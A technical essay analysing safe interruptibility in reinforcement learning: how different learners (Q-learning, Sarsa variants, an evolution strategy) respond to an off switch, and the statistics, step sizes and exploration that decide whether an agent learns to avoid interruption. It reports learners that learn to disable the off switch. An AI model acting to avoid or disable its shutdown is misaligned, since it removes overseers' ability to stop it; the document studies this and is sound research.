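A modified-action Markov decision process extends the Markov decision process, the standard description of a reinforcement learning problem by its states, actions, transition probabilities, rewards and discount factor. It adds a function P_A(a | π, s), the probability that the agent executes action a in state s when its own policy is π. If nothing interferes, P_A is the agent's policy. Orseau and Armstrong's interruption scheme is a special case, but the function can also represent damaged motors or a supervisor who inspects the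 whole policy before letting the agent act.

Sarsa can be extended to this setting in two ways. Empirical Sarsa uses the next action the agent actually executes. Virtual Sarsa draws the next action from the agent's own policy, even if a different action is executed, which makes it a more general form of Safe Sarsa. Both are on-policy methods in the usual sense, but only Empirical Sarsa includes the override in its update.

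Langlois and Everitt compared these two with Q-learning and with UH-CMA-ES, an evolution strategy. Such a strategy tries many slightly different policies and moves towards those with higher total reward, without estimating the value of individual actions. They ran all four on the off-switch grid and on a small version of another environment from Leike and colleagues, in which a flask of whisky gives a small reward but makes most of the agent's later actions random.

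| Learner | Next action in the update | Type | Disables the switch | Drinks the whisky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | The best one available | Off-policy | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | One drawn from its own policy | On-policy | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | The one executed | On-policy | Yes | No |
| UH-CMA-ES | None, only the total return | On-policy | Yes | No |

The three on-policy learners differ, and Virtual Sarsa behaves like Q-learning. Whether the interruption enters a learner's value estimates depends on the equation those estimates satisfy once they have converged. P_A doesn't appear in the equations for Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa, so their estimates converge to the values of a world without overrides, provided that the agent keeps trying every action in every state. UH-CMA-ES compares the rewards that policies actually obtain, so anything that lowers a policy's rewards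 counts against it.

Empirical Sarsa falls in between. It accounts for overrides at later steps but not for an override of the action it is about to choose. In the two-step example, it would learn to avoid the corridor because someone may stop it there. If it ended up in the corridor anyway, it would still prefer to walk on, since its estimate for walking on comes only from trips on which it did so.

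The results on the off-switch grid are reasonably clear but not perfectly stable. Langlois and Everitt trained each learner for at least 10 million steps and report that repeated runs of the same learner ended with the same choice. They used a fixed step size of 0.1 on this grid because learners with a shrinking step size were extremely slow to learn how much reward an interruption loses them. With the fixed step size, individual runs of Virtual Sarsa sometimes switched between strategies, and its average probability of disabling the switch rose at the very end of training. They attribute this to instability, which seems likely because Virtual Sarsa's estimates have been proven to converge when step sizes shrink properly.

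They also changed the grid slightly. In the original, a frozen agent occupies the same cell as an agent passing through, so you can't tell from its position whether it can still move. They added a separate cell for the frozen agent so that the chance of an override depends only on the current state. They didn't expect this to affect the final behaviour.

The whisky results show that a learner that ignores all overrides isn't always desirable. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa leave the off switch alone, as the designers want, but they also drink the whisky, because they value the rest of the episode as if they could still walk straight to the goal. A designer can get the intended behaviour in both environments by storing the executed action after an interruption and the intended action after the whisky. Q-learning then ignores the switch and learns to avoid the flask.

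Both groups of researchers used an interruption probability of 50%, although the original program has a setting for it. At 1%, the direct path would average 40.6 points and the path via the button 38. A learner that counts every interruption should then leave the button alone, just like one that counts none, so the two couldn't be told apart by their final behaviour. At 10%, the direct path would average only 27.8 points. Empirical Sarsa should then press the button if it trains for long enough, while Q-learning should still ignore it.

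## How many exposures does it take to detect a rare interruption?

Even if every interruption enters a learner's updates in full, the learner can't respond to one that hasn't happened yet. If each exposure carries the same probability p, the first interruption comes after 1/p exposures on average, and the chance of getting through n exposures without one is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−pn)

If the probability of an interruption on each exposure is p = 1/10,000, a learner has a 37% chance of encountering none in its first 10,000 exposures. That chance falls to about 5% after 30,000 exposures, or 3/p. Half of all learners encounter their first interruption within about 6,900 exposures.

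When interruptions are this rare, only the product of their probability per exposure (p) and the number of exposures (n) matters. *Best arm identification in rare events* (Bhattacharjee, Vijayan and Juneja, 2023) states the general result that the waiting time approaches an exponential distribution. A learner with 1,000 exposures at p = 1/1,000 is in practically the same position as one with a million exposures at p = 1/1,000,000.

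Collecting this many exposures on real machines quickly becomes expensive. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026) gives the example of a Go2 robot that fails on about 0.036% of runs. At that rate, it takes about 2,800 runs on average to see one failure and 280,000 to see 100. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the same problem for language models, which may behave safely in a small test and then reveal dangerous information among billions of requests. The paper forecasts such failures by measuring how likely each test query is to produce one and extrapolating from the highest probabilities. A model-free learner can't do this because it observes only whether an interruption happened, not how likely it was.

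### Telling p from the break-even probability

One interruption isn't enough evidence that avoidance is worthwhile, because it could easily come from a switch that someone uses on 0.5% of trips, which is below the break-even probability of 1%.

Suppose that the true p is 2% and the learner has to tell it from 1%. An interruption is twice as likely at 2%, so it doubles the odds in favour of 2%. An uninterrupted trip is slightly more likely at 1%, so it lowers those odds by about 1%. On a logarithmic scale, the average evidence from one trip is

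0.02 × ln(0.02/0.01) + 0.98 × ln(0.98/0.99) ≈ 0.0039

This average is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two probabilities. For any p and q it is

kl(p, q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

Let δ be the highest acceptable chance of reaching the wrong answer. The evidence then has to add up to about ln(1/δ), which is 3.0 for an error of 5%. The number of exposures needed is therefore about

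ln(1/δ) / kl(p, p*) = 3.0/0.0039 ≈ 770

*On the Complexity of Best-Arm Identification in Multi-Armed Bandit Models* (Kaufmann, Cappé and Garivier, 2014) proves lower bounds of this form for bandit problems, in which a learner repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs. The bounds apply to any procedure that keeps its chance of error below δ whichever option is better. The simple formula is most accurate for small δ. *A Bad Arm Existence Checking Problem* (2019) gives a sharper bound for deciding whether an option's average payoff is above a threshold, and at δ = 5% that bound is about 680 exposures.

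Both figures assume that the procedure can stop as soon as it has enough evidence. A training run of fixed length would need roughly 1,600 exposures to keep both kinds of error at 5%.

Q-learning can change its behaviour much sooner than this, after a single interruption if the step size is 0.1, but it does so whether or not the detour is better. The bound limits how soon a learner can reliably identify the better option. A learner with a constant step size may never do so reliably, because it gives old exposures less and less weight.

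| True interruption probability | Exposures needed to tell it from 1% | Interruptions expected among them |
|---|---:|---:|
| 10% | 21 | 2 |
| 5% | 73 | 4 |
| 3% | 230 | 7 |
| 2% | 770 | 15 |
| 1.5% | 2,700 | 41 |
| 1.1% | 61,000 | 670 |
| 0.5% | 1,900 | 10 |
| 0% | 300 | 0 |

The number rises steeply as p approaches p*. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012) gives limits on the divergence that explain why:

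2(p − q)² ≤ kl(p, q) ≤ (p − q)²/(q(1 − q))

Both limits shrink with the square of the gap, so halving a small gap roughly quadruples the number of exposures. But a mistake near p* loses very few points. At p = 1.1%, for example, a learner that wrongly keeps to the short route loses only 0.1 points a trip.

In the off-switch grid of Leike and colleagues, the interruption probability p is 50% and p* is only about 2.8%, so three crossings are enough to tell the two apart. If p were 4%, it would take about 1,300 crossings. The paper's learners needed far more than three crossings, mainly because they also had to learn their way around the grid.

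### When p and p* shrink together

Suppose the loss grows to 1,000 points, so that p* falls to 0.1%, and the true probability falls to 0.2%. The short route still loses 2 points a trip on average, and avoiding the switch still loses 1. But the learner now needs about 7,700 exposures to tell p from p*. With a loss of 10,000 points and a probability of 0.02%, it needs about 77,000. In both cases, the expected number of interruptions among those exposures is about 15. When p is a fixed multiple of p*, the learner needs about the same number of interruptions however rare they are, so it needs more exposures when they are rarer.

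Bhattacharjee and colleagues derive this scaling for rare rewards in general, with online advertising in mind, where perhaps one viewer in a thousand clicks. In a test with three options that gave rewards at rates on the order of one in a thousand, an existing near-optimal method took 0.93 million samples to find the best option at a target error of 1%. Their own method took about a twelfth of the computing time but needed slightly more samples, 0.98 million.

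Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, also find that the number of informative events matters. They used reinforcement learning to train small language models on puzzles in which the right action was rare. The algorithm compared attempts in groups, and each run learned the action either everywhere or not at all. The expected number of groups in which the action won predicted the outcome, with even odds at about 35 groups. This held for groups of 4 to 256 attempts, although settings such as the learning rate moved the threshold. The rare event was a success, so the figure of 35 doesn't carry over to interruptions, but the result suggests counting informative events instead of training steps.

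A learner that considers only the worst possible outcome doesn't need to compare p with p*. In *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Iterated CVaR Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model*, Deng, Khan and Zou (2025) study such a learner with a simulator that can sample from any state and action. They prove that the number of samples it needs for each state-action pair is proportional to 1/p_min, up to logarithmic factors, where p_min is the probability of the rarest possible transition. Their algorithm builds a model from the samples, but the matching lower bound applies to any algorithm. The learner has to see the worst outcome only once. At p = 2%, it has a 95% chance of seeing it within 150 exposures, whereas telling 2% from 1% takes 770. But it then also avoids the switch at p = 0.1%, however much better the short route is on average.

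### Why a small sample misleads

If 1,000 copies of a learner that averages its returns each take the short route 10 times at p = 2%, about 817 of them will meet no interruption and estimate 100. Another 167 will meet exactly one and estimate 90, and the remaining 16 or so will estimate 80 or less. These estimates average 98, which is the correct value, but no single copy has that estimate.

Larger and rarer losses make the estimates more lopsided. With a loss of 10,000 and a probability of 0.02%, the short route again loses 2 points a trip on average. After 100 trips, 98% of copies still estimate the average loss at zero and prefer the short route. Nearly all the others estimate it at 100 points a trip, 50 times too high.

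The variance of the return from one trip is L²p(1 − p), which is 196 in the first case and about 20,000 in the second. The learner therefore needs about 100 times as many trips in the second case to estimate the same average loss with the same precision. Bootstrapping can reduce the variance in tasks with many steps, but it can't provide data on interruptions that never occurred.

*Safe Start* (2026) uses a general inequality to bound the sample size needed to estimate p itself:

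P(|p̂ − p| > εp) ≤ (1 − p)/(ε²pn)

where p̂ is the observed share of interruptions and ε is the permitted relative error, not the exploration rate. To guarantee an estimate within 10% of the truth, with a 5% chance of failure, this bound requires about 2,000/p exposures, or 20 million at p = 1/10,000. It is a cautious bound, and a learner that only has to choose a route rarely needs such precision.

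Policy-gradient methods have the same difficulty. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) proves a limit for rewards that are zero unless a rare event occurs. The signal-to-noise ratio of a single update, which is the average update in any given direction divided by the typical size of an update, is at most the square root of the event's probability. For an event with probability 1/10,000, the ratio is at most 1%. Averaging n independent updates improves it by a factor of √n, so the learner needs at least 10,000 exposures before the signal is as large as the noise. The two-route example has rewards of this kind if the learner first subtracts the usual return of 100, which leaves 0 for an uninterrupted trip and −100 for an interruption.

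### Making rare events common in a simulator

Developers who train in a simulator don't have to wait for rare events at their natural rate. Frank, Mannor and Precup (2008), in *Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Rare Events*, study events that greatly affect the return but don't depend on the agent's current action, such as a gust of wind that rolls a robot over. At each step, the environment follows its normal dynamics with probability 1 − p and moves to a rare-event state with probability p. Their method raises this probability to some higher value p̂ in the simulator. It then multiplies the target of each update by a weight:

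p/p̂, if the rare event occurs

(1 − p)/(1 − p̂), if it does not

This correction is called importance sampling. Suppose that the true probability is 0.1% but the simulator interrupts half of all trips. Interrupted trips get a weight of 0.002 and uninterrupted trips a weight of 1.998, so the short route is worth

0.5 × 0.002 × 0 + 0.5 × 1.998 × 100 = 99.9

which is correct. Without the weights, the learner would value the route at 50 and take a detour that isn't worthwhile.

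Their algorithm, REASA, also adjusts p̂ as it learns. It starts p̂ at 50% and samples the rare event more often in states where the event accounts for a larger share of the value. Frank and colleagues prove that the value estimates converge to the correct values, whether they are stored in a table or computed as weighted sums of features (linear function approximation).

The first test of REASA used randomly generated environments with ten ordinary states and one rare-event state, which the agent entered with probability 0.1% per step. An ordinary step earned about 1 point, while entering the rare-event state earned about 10,000. Although the event was a gain rather than a loss, it was just as hard to estimate. The comparison was TD(λ), a standard method that learns values from prediction errors, which was run at the natural event rate. It got 2,300 steps for every step of REASA, enough for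 a 90% chance of at least one rare event. REASA still produced better estimates over 70 runs, and it nearly matched a method that could alter every transition probability in the simulator.

In the second test, which was closer to a real application, an agent had to build and maintain a telecommunications network between ten North American cities. It followed a fixed rule that joined them with nine links and no spare routes, so a single broken link cut the network in two and led to large penalties. Each link failed about once every 1,460 days. REASA raised the rate to about once every 54 days, which gave a 15.5% chance per day that at least one link would fail. Frank and colleagues give the natural chance as 0.896%, although nine independent links with the stated failure rate would give about 0.6%. REASA's estimate settled quickly, while the TD(λ) estimate fluctuated widely over 2,000 simulated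 ten-year episodes and reached the same value only in longer runs.

The method needs a simulator with an adjustable event rate, and it must be given the true p. It therefore estimates the loss from an interruption but not how often one occurs, which is the harder part of telling p from p*. Frank and colleagues expect that learning p from data would be difficult in practice. They also evaluate only fixed behaviour, so a developer using their method on the two-route problem would evaluate each route separately and then compare them.

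Importance sampling has since become useful for much rarer events. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, estimate how often a language model's random choices lead to a rare outcome. They alter the model's weights to make the outcome more common, then correct for the change. In their most verifiable settings, for events with a probability below one in ten million, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling for the same computation. It estimates the risk of the outcome but doesn't train the model to avoid it.

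### When the loss has no limit

Many bandit algorithms use only the range of possible payoffs, and rare, large losses make that range very wide. With a range of 100 points and a difference of 1 point between the routes, a guarantee based on the range alone requires about 15,000 exposures, roughly twenty times the 770 calculated above. If the loss is ten times larger and the probabilities are ten times smaller, this guarantee requires 100 times as many exposures, although the number actually needed grows only tenfold.

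Paul Christiano's *Learning with catastrophes* (2016) proposes a general model of learning in which some failures are too harmful to allow even once. *Online learning 3: Adversarial bandit learning with catastrophes* addresses this problem for bandits. It notes that standard methods often incur regret (the reward a learner misses by not making the best choices) proportional to the range of payoffs. An earlier version of this work separated learning into an exploration phase, in which catastrophes do no real harm, and a deployment phase. A learner that can guess well which situations are dangerous can practise on them during exploration, much as REASA practises on rare events.

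Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, remove the safe exploration phase. At each step, their agent sees an input and either acts or abstains. Acting earns a reward of at most 1, with no lower limit, while abstaining earns 0 and reveals nothing about what acting would have earned. They prove that an agent that always acts on the first step can have infinite expected regret. In the proof, the reward for acting falls in proportion to the input's unfamiliarity, which has an infinite mean, so the expected loss from acting on the first step is also infinite.

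Caution doesn't always solve the problem either. If every input is very unfamiliar, acting might always earn a reward of 1 or always be disastrous, and the agent can't find out which without trying. For more favourable cases, Liaw and Plaut give an algorithm that acts only on inputs close enough to familiar ones. Its average regret per step falls to zero.

In Plaut, Zhu and Russell's *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024), the agent can instead ask a mentor what to do, and it tries to maximise its chance of never causing a catastrophe. In general, an agent that doesn't keep asking at a constant rate is nearly certain to cause one in the worst case. But if the mentor's behaviour is simple enough to learn and similar situations call for similar actions, the agent can ask less and less often while its risk of catastrophe approaches the mentor's.

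An interruption in the two-route example isn't a catastrophe in this sense, because the learner can go through the 15 or so interruptions it needs to tell 2% from 1%. Outside a simulator, a robot that is switched off for good is interrupted only once, and that experience can change later behaviour only if another learner trains on the record.

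## Does the learner forget one interruption before the next?

Distinguishing p = 2% from p = 1% takes about 770 exposures if the learner makes full use of each one. But a Q-learner keeps only one number per action, and with a constant step size, each new trip reduces the weight of every earlier trip. If interruptions are rare enough, the effect of one may fade before the next occurs.

To see this effect alone, suppose that the agent takes the short route on every trip, whatever its estimates are, so that the rate of exposure is fixed. (An agent that acts on its estimates would take the detour after an interruption, which slows the recovery.) Let D be the dent in the estimate for the short route, meaning how far it is below 100. Each trip changes the dent as follows:

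D ← (1 − α)D + αL, if there is an interruption

D ← (1 − α)D, if there is not

The first interruption makes a dent, D, of αL, and each uninterrupted trip then multiplies it by 1 − α. The learner prefers the detour while D is greater than c. At α = 0.1, the dent starts at 10 points and falls to 9 after one trip and 8.1 after two. It is 1.09 after 21 uninterrupted trips and 0.98 after 22, when the learner prefers the short route again.

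On average, the share of a dent that remains just before the next interruption is

p/(p + α − pα)

With a learning rate of α = 0.1 and an interruption probability of p = 0.1%, an average of 1% of an interruption's effect on the learner's value estimate remains when the next one occurs, so the learner responds to nearly every interruption as if it were the first. With α = 0.001 and p = 2%, 95% remains, so the effects accumulate.

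Fading does not change the long-run average of D, which is pL at any constant step size. It changes how widely the estimate swings around that average. The variance of the estimate settles at

α/(2 − α) × p(1 − p)L²

The learner's estimate has the same variance as a plain average of (2 − α)/α trips. With α = 0.1, its estimate for the short route is therefore about as precise as an average of the last 19 trips. At p = 2%, there is a 68% chance that 19 trips pass without an interruption.

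| Step size α | Dent from one interruption | Uninterrupted trips until the short route leads again | Trips in an equally precise plain average | Standard deviation of the estimate at p = 2% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.5 | 50 | 6 | 3 | 8.1 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 22 | 19 | 3.2 |
| 0.02 | 2 | 35 | 99 | 1.4 |
| 0.001 | 0.1 | 0 | 1,999 | 0.3 |

### Large steps: one interruption is enough, for a while

A single interruption reverses the learner's preference if αL > c, or equivalently, if the step size α is larger than the break-even probability p* = c/L. This condition doesn't depend on the actual interruption probability.

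The reversal is short, though. With a larger step size α, an interruption lowers the route's estimated value more, but the estimate also recovers faster. The reversal lasts longest when α is about 0.027, and even then it lasts only 37 trips. If someone uses the switch once in a thousand trips, the learner prefers the detour at most about 4% of the time.

At α = 0.1, the learner prefers the detour on about 2% of trips when p = 0.1%, 20% when p = 1% and 38% when p = 2%. It prefers the detour more than half the time only when p reaches nearly 3%, although the detour is better on average from p = 1%. More training doesn't raise these percentages, because the estimate has already settled into a long-run pattern of dropping and recovering. At p = 2%, whether the learner has "learned to avoid" the switch therefore depends on when training stops.

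### Small steps: many interruptions add up

If αL < c, one interruption cannot reverse the preference. At α = 0.001 it takes at least 11, fairly close together. With p = 2% the average dent after n trips is

2 × (1 − 0.999ⁿ)

which passes 1 point after about 690 trips and 14 interruptions. It then approaches 2 points, and since the standard deviation is only 0.3, the learner prefers the detour more than 99.9% of the time. With p = 0.5% the average dent levels off at half a point and the learner nearly always keeps its preference for the short route. Small steps thus make the learner respond to pL, as the break-even calculation assumes.

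A step size just below p* is still too large. At α = 0.009, each interruption lowers the learner's estimate by 0.9 points, so a second one within about 240 trips pushes the total drop past 1 point. That happens often at p = 0.5%, a rate at which the detour is the worse route. A better guide is the fixed run of 1,600 exposures, which can tell 2% from 1% with both kinds of error near 5%. A constant step size of about 0.00125, an eighth of p*, gives the same precision.

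Rarer and larger losses require even smaller steps. With a loss of 10,000 points, p* is 0.01%, and a step size of 0.001 is ten times too large to prevent reversals. One interruption lowers the learner's estimate for the direct route by 10 points, and it takes about 2,300 uninterrupted trips for that drop to shrink below 1 point. At p = 0.02%, interruptions come 5,000 trips apart on average, so the learner again prefers the detour only about 38% of the time.

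### Step sizes that shrink

The usual alternative is a step size of 1/N, where N counts the updates to that estimate. For a single action, this produces the average of all returns so far. George and Powell (2006) note that this is the unbiased estimate with the lowest variance when the source of the data doesn't change. In the two-route example, the average converges to 100 − pL for any p, so the learner eventually ranks the routes correctly unless p equals p*.

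A plain average gives all data equal weight, as the textbook appendix *A.1 Rolling Average* points out, so it adapts slowly when conditions change. If the switch stays idle for 10,000 trips and then comes into use with p = 2%, the average takes another 10,000 trips to fall to 99. A constant step size gives recent data more weight but makes the estimate noisier.

Learning takes even longer if the loss has to pass through several estimates. In the corridor version of the example, an interruption first lowers the estimate for walking on, which then lowers the estimate for the short route. With 1/N steps, the second estimate averages all the first estimate's past values, including those from before the switch was in use. The table gives the approximate number of exposures before the estimate for the short route falls, on average, to 99.

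| Estimates the loss must pass through | Step size 1/N, after 10,000 idle trips | Constant step size of 0.001 |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1 | 10,000 | 690 |
| 2 | 44,000 | 1,700 |
| 3 | 135,000 | 2,700 |

Even-Dar and Mansour (2003), in *Learning Rates for Q-learning*, analyse this slowness in general. They prove with a simple example that, with a step size of 1/N, the time Q-learning needs can grow exponentially with 1/(1 − γ). With a step size of 1/N^ω, where ω is between ½ and 1, the time grows only polynomially.

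A frozen agent shows where the exponential comes from. Suppose it loses 1 point per step forever and each update bootstraps from the estimate for the same frozen state. At γ = 0.99, the correct value is −100. Each update removes a fraction α(1 − γ) of the remaining error, because the target includes 99% of the old estimate. With α = 1/N, these fractions are 0.01/1, 0.01/2, 0.01/3 and so on, and their sum grows only logarithmically.

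| Step size | Updates needed to halve the error at γ = 0.99 |
|---|---:|
| Constant 0.1 | 693 |
| 1/N^0.6 | about 4,300 |
| 1/N^0.8 | about 700,000 |
| 1/N | about 7 × 10²⁹ |

At γ = 0.9 the last figure would be only about 530.

*Understanding the Asymptotic Transience of Q-Learning via Distributional Expansion* (2026) studies a remedy that keeps the 1/N shape but enlarges the numerator. The step size is A/(N + N₀), where A and N₀ are constants, and the paper's analysis of the error's distribution requires A(1 − γ) to exceed ½. At γ = 0.99, A must therefore exceed 50, while plain 1/N has an A of 1. With A = 60 and N₀ = 59, the frozen agent's error halves in about 130 updates. Plain 1/N still converges in the limit, because that does not require A(1 − γ) to exceed ½.

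### The step size on the off-switch grid

This slowness is why Langlois and Everitt used a constant step size of 0.1 on the off-switch grid, although they used 1/N steps in most of their experiments. They did not try other constant values.

An agent in the frozen cell of their grid stays there and loses a point per step, and the discount factor is 0.99, so the calculation for the frozen agent roughly applies. Ignoring the limit on episode length, 10 million updates with step sizes of 1/N, one for every step of an entire training run, would bring the estimate from 0 to only about −15. The same step sizes worked well in a three-state task in which the agent chose between doing a job in simulation and doing it for real. All rewards in that task arrived on the second step, and all 100 runs of each learner ended with the same behaviour.

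The constant step size probably also explains why some runs of Virtual Sarsa kept switching strategies. With a constant step size, noise from the agent's random moves keeps the estimates from settling, which can cause switching even when the learner ignores interruptions.

On this grid, a learner that counts interruptions was in no danger of forgetting one before the next. Suppose the crossing is a single choice, an interruption loses 142 points, avoiding the crossing loses 4, and half of all crossings are interrupted. Interruptions then lower the crossing's estimated value by 71 points on average. With a learning rate (α) of 0.1, it would take 28 uninterrupted crossings in a row to shrink that reduction below 4 points, and the chance of such a streak is about 1 in 270 million. If only 5% of crossings were interrupted, avoiding the crossing would still be worthwhile, but the average reduction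 would be about 7 points and six uninterrupted crossings would be enough.

### What the convergence theorems promise

The standard theorems for Q-learning with a table require the learner to update every pair of state and action infinitely often, with step sizes that satisfy two conditions:

∑α = ∞ and ∑α² < ∞

The first condition keeps the steps large enough in total to overcome any starting value or run of bad luck. The second makes them shrink fast enough for the noise to die out. If both hold and rewards are bounded, the estimates converge to the correct values with probability 1. Step sizes of 1/N meet both conditions, and so does 1/N^ω for ω above ½. A constant step size fails the second. Langlois and Everitt used a constant step size on the off-switch grid, so the theorems they prove for their learners do not cover those runs.

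The theorems guarantee eventual convergence for every p above zero, but not convergence within any given time. If an interruption has a one-in-a-billion chance of occurring at each exposure and causes a loss large enough to make avoidance worthwhile, Q-learning converges to the right preference, provided the interruption enters its updates. But a run of a million exposures has a 99.9% chance of containing no interruption for the agent to learn from.

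*Hitting-Time Bounds for Asynchronous Q-Learning* (2026) proves that Q-learning with a suitable constant step size brings all its estimates within a chosen error, with a chosen probability, by the end of a long enough finite run. Up to logarithmic factors, the main part of the required length is inversely proportional to the squared error times the frequency of the rarest state-action pair. A frozen state that the agent seldom enters would therefore lengthen the required run in proportion to its rarity.

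These guarantees are very conservative. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the two routes at p = 2% differ by 0.01, so an error below 0.005 in each estimate ensures the right ranking. The theorem's step size for that error is less than one hundred-millionth, but 0.001 is already small enough in the two-route example. The bound therefore helps little in predicting when a particular learner will start to avoid the switch.

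### The spread and bias that remain

Zhang and Xie (2024) prove in *Constant Stepsize Q-learning* that, with a small enough constant step size, the distribution of the learner's estimates approaches a fixed distribution exponentially fast, provided that the agent's behaviour doesn't change during learning. But convergence can still be slow. If the rarest state-action pair makes up 1% of steps, then at γ = 0.99 and α = 0.1 their bound on the squared distance from that fixed distribution would halve only about every 140,000 steps.

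In the two-route example, the estimate for each route is right on average, but the estimate one step earlier is also slightly too high on average, because Q-learning bases it on the higher of the two. Suppose that p is exactly 1%, so both routes are worth 99. At α = 0.001, the estimate for the short route varies around 99 with a standard deviation of 0.22, while the estimate for the other route stays at 99. The higher of the two averages about 99.09, because it rises when the short route's estimate goes above 99 but never falls below 99.

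Zhang and Xie (2026), in *Steady-State Convergence of Stochastic Approximation*, show that such ties matter in general. The spread of the estimates is proportional to √α, where α is the step size. The bias is proportional to α if every state has a single best action, but if two actions tie for best, it can be proportional to √α, which is much larger when α is small. In the example, quadrupling the step size to 0.004 doubles the bias to about 0.18. So when a learner is near break-even, its preference is least certain and its estimate of the choice's value is most biased.

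Averaging the estimates over the second half of training removes most of the spread but not the bias. To reduce the bias too, Zhang and Xie run Q-learning with step sizes α, 2α and 4α and combine the three averages so that the leading errors cancel. This worked in their tests both with and without ties.

Ordinary Q-learning chooses between the two routes by its latest estimates. A learner with α = 0.1 that instead chose by its average estimates over several thousand exposures would not change its preference after every interruption.

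Gradually reducing the step size can have a similar effect. *Sharp asymptotic theory for Q-learning with LD2Z learning rate and its generalization* analyses step sizes that start high and fall in a straight line to zero at the end of a run of known length. If α falls this way from 0.1 over 10,000 exposures, the final estimate is about as precise as a plain average of 700 trips, compared with an average of 19 trips if α stays at 0.1. At p = 2%, the standard deviation of the final estimate is about 0.5 points, half the difference between the two routes, so the learner would usually, but not always, finish with the right preference.

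## How does exploration decide whether avoidance is found and kept?

A learner with a step size of 0.1 needs 22 uninterrupted trips to recover from an interruption, assuming it takes the short route every time. But while an agent that acts on its estimates prefers the detour, it takes the short route only when it chooses at random, so it gathers evidence about the switch far more slowly. The agent also has to find the avoiding act by random choice in the first place, which is easy when the act is one of two routes and much harder when it is a string of moves that ends at a button.

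### Stumbling on the avoiding act

Making a share ε of choices at random is known as ε-greedy exploration. With m actions available, the agent makes any particular random move with probability ε/m. An act that needs k particular moves, none of which the agent would otherwise make, therefore happens with probability

(ε/m)ᵏ

on each attempt. *Temporally-Extended ε-Greedy Exploration* (2020) points out that this figure is the same for every sequence of k exploratory moves. Raising ε makes all of them more likely, but it can't favour the useful one.

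In Leike and colleagues' off-switch grid, an agent that has learned the direct path reaches the button only if it makes two random moves down, each chosen from four directions. At ε = 0.1, the chance of this is 0.025², or 1 in 1,600 episodes. At ε = 0.01, the final value for their Rainbow learner, it is 1 in 160,000. If the button were five cells down, the chance at ε = 0.1 would be about 1 in 100 million. An agent that moved entirely at random would make those five moves once in 1,024 attempts, so nearly all such discoveries happen early in training, while ε is still high.

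The formula slightly understates how easily the agent reaches the button, because the agent can also wander there by a longer path. But the trend is real. *The many faces of optimism* (2008) notes that the time ε-greedy exploration needs can grow exponentially with the number of states. One remedy is to repeat a random action for several steps, so that a single lucky choice can carry the agent down both cells. Another, used in *TempoRL* (2021), is to let the agent learn how long to repeat each action. On a 23-by-23 grid, an agent that only repeated random actions needed on average twice as many steps as TempoRL to reach the goal.

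Policy-gradient learners explore through the randomness of their own policy rather than a separate ε, and training tends to reduce that randomness. In the puzzles Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues gave to language models, a key usually works, but a hammer becomes the better choice after the key has failed twice. When the models' earlier training text seldom showed this switch, reinforcement learning cut the small probability they gave it by between a quarter and a half. The models kept earning reward with the key and tried the hammer too rarely for its rewards to outweigh that.

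### When exploration ends before the first interruption

Developers commonly reduce ε during training. *TempoRL* compares three schedules over 10,000 episodes: a constant 0.1, a linear decay from 1 to 0, and a logarithmic decay from 1 to 0.00001. The linear schedule explored too much and the logarithmic schedule too little, and both hurt the agent's performance. For a two-move act like pressing the button, with one attempt per episode, the linear schedule gives about 208 expected tries and the constant rate about six. Only 0.2 of those 208 tries are expected in the last thousand episodes.

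Suppose the two-route agent follows the straight-line schedule and the interruption probability is 0.01%, a hundredth of break-even. The agent takes the short route about 7,500 times while exploring, and there is a 47% chance that none of those trips is interrupted. It also takes the detour about 2,500 times, so it learns that the detour is worth 99.

Then someone uses the switch. At a step size of 0.1, this one interruption is enough to make the agent prefer the detour, and with ε at zero it takes the detour on every later trip. Its estimate for the short route never rises again, because only trips by that route change it. The same thing happens at any p above zero, and a smaller p only lengthens the wait for the first interruption.

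The result is the opposite if the agent has never tried the detour and its table starts at zero. The short route never earns less than zero, so its estimate stays above the detour's, which is still zero, even if someone uses the switch on 60% of trips. Starting every estimate above anything the agent could earn avoids this, because the agent then tries each route early on and earns less than it estimated.

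### Avoidance slows its own correction

If ε stays at 0.1, an agent that prefers the detour still takes the short route on 5% of trips, because half of its random choices pick that route. The 22 exposures it needs to recover then take about 440 trips.

At p = 0.2%, a fifth of break-even, interruptions are on average 500 exposures apart. An agent that prefers the short route takes it on 95% of trips and gets through 500 exposures in about 526 trips. So it spends roughly 440 trips avoiding, 526 not avoiding, and so on in turn. A second interruption during recovery sometimes prolongs the avoidance, which brings its average length to about 453 trips. The share of trips on which the agent prefers the detour is therefore

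453 / (453 + 526) ≈ 46%

although the short route is better by 0.8 points a trip.

This calculation assumes that interruptions are independent, that each one enters the estimate in full, that the estimate for the detour stays at 99, and that a random choice is equally likely to pick either route. It also describes a long run, since one cycle of avoidance and recovery lasts nearly 1,000 trips and a run of that length might contain no interruption.

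The table gives the long-run share of trips on which a learner with a step size of 0.1 prefers the detour. In the second column, the learner sees the result of the short route on every trip.

| Interruption probability | Result seen on every trip | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.01 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.01% | 0.2% | 4% | 30% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 30% | 82% |
| 0.2% | 4% | 46% | 90% |
| 1% (break-even) | 20% | 83% | 98% |
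| 2% | 38% | 92% | 99% |

With a small ε, the learner spends half its time avoiding when p is about ε/44. That is 0.23% for ε = 0.1 and 0.023% for ε = 0.01, compared with nearly 3% for a learner that sees every result. Above break-even, the feedback helps by keeping the learner on the better route for 92% of trips instead of 38%. Below break-even, it does slight harm. At p = 0.2% and ε = 0.1, the unnecessary detours lose about 0.4 points a trip.

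Less exploration leads to more avoidance here once the agent knows the detour, but it also makes it harder to find a way to avoid interruption that the agent doesn't yet know.

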